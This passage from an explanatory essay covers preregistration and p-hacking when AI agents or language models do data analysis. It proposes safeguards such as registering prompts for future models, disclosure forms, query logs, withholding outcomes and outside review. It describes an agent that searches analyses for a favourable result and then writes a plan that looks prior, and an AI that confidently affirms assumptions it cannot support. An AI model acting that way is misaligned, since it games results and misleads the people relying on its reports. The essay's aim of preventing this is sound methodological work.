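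A simpler question, "When was each column recorded?", would expose the licence problem. Ashton doesn't include this question in her requirements for matching, although her data audit covers the data's timing. She also warns that an analyst who asks an AI whether the data meet the assumptions may get a confident yes. If the user can't judge that answer, the error remains even after they sign the contract.

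### Plans written after the results

An agent can also run the analyses first and write the plan afterwards. Because these searches take little time, a company could look for a good result in the morning and register a matching plan in the afternoon. The plan's time stamp would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the analyses had already been run.

A researcher who uses a language model to label text can keep changing the prompt until the labels support a claim, then preregister that prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the prompt and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

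The tests used 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks in which the claimed effect did not exist. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven such combinations produced no false effect.

The threshold for a false effect was low, so some of these combinations may have originally met it by chance. In the second task, models saw 100 pairs of days and judged which day's meals had fewer calories. A false effect meant choosing the later day in at least 53 pairs, and random answers would reach that threshold about 31% of the time.

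For causal questions, the equivalent is to register a plan now and apply it to data that don't exist yet, such as next quarter's churn. This prevents the agent from searching those data for a result before it writes the plan, but it requires waiting for the data and isn't possible for a question about a single past event.

Another option is to disclose the search. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a form on which researchers state how many prompts and models they tried before registering and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Her form is for experiments on agents' behaviour, but a company could ask the same about specifications. It should also keep an automatic, time-stamped log of every query to the data, across every session and every copy of the file, since people may forget or hide what they tried.

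### Planning without the outcomes

A company can prevent most of this by withholding the outcomes until somebody has registered the plan. For the northern support calls, it would withhold the churn figures for the first year with calls. The agent could still inspect the earlier trends, count the customers, calculate how precise the estimate will be and test its code on invented figures. In the training file, the agent could compare how many participants and non-participants have a licence without knowing who found a job.

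Withholding the outcomes makes part of Ashton's audit harder, because the analyst is supposed to check the outcomes for changes in coding. The company could show the agent the employment data in the training file but hide who took the course. The agent could then find missing or impossible values but could not calculate an effect.

People may still know roughly what the hidden data contain. A manager who has watched churn fall all year can guess which comparison will look best. Shin points out that a language model may also have learned about the period the data cover during training, even if the data were never in its working folder.

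A knowledgeable reviewer can check the plan at this stage, before a welcome result makes its flaws easier to overlook. Some journals do this through registered reports, in which editors and reviewers provisionally accept a study before they know its main results. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that reviewers can judge a study without its results even if it wasn't preregistered. A company could remove the estimates from a finished analysis and send the rest to a reviewer. This would reduce the reviewer's bias, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had tried other analyses first.

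Ashton thinks her contract also needs outside review, because a team under pressure may relax its own commitments. She suggests a check by a colleague or a hostile reviewer for routine work, and by a methods specialist outside the analyst's reporting line when more is at stake.

Review also has limits, because the statisticians who judged Miao and colleagues' analyses hardly agreed with one another. If reviewers disagree about which of two defensible specifications to use, the company can commit to reporting both, or to a full multiverse analysis. But if they disagree about whether the course taught people to drive, the company should find the licence dates before it approves any plan.
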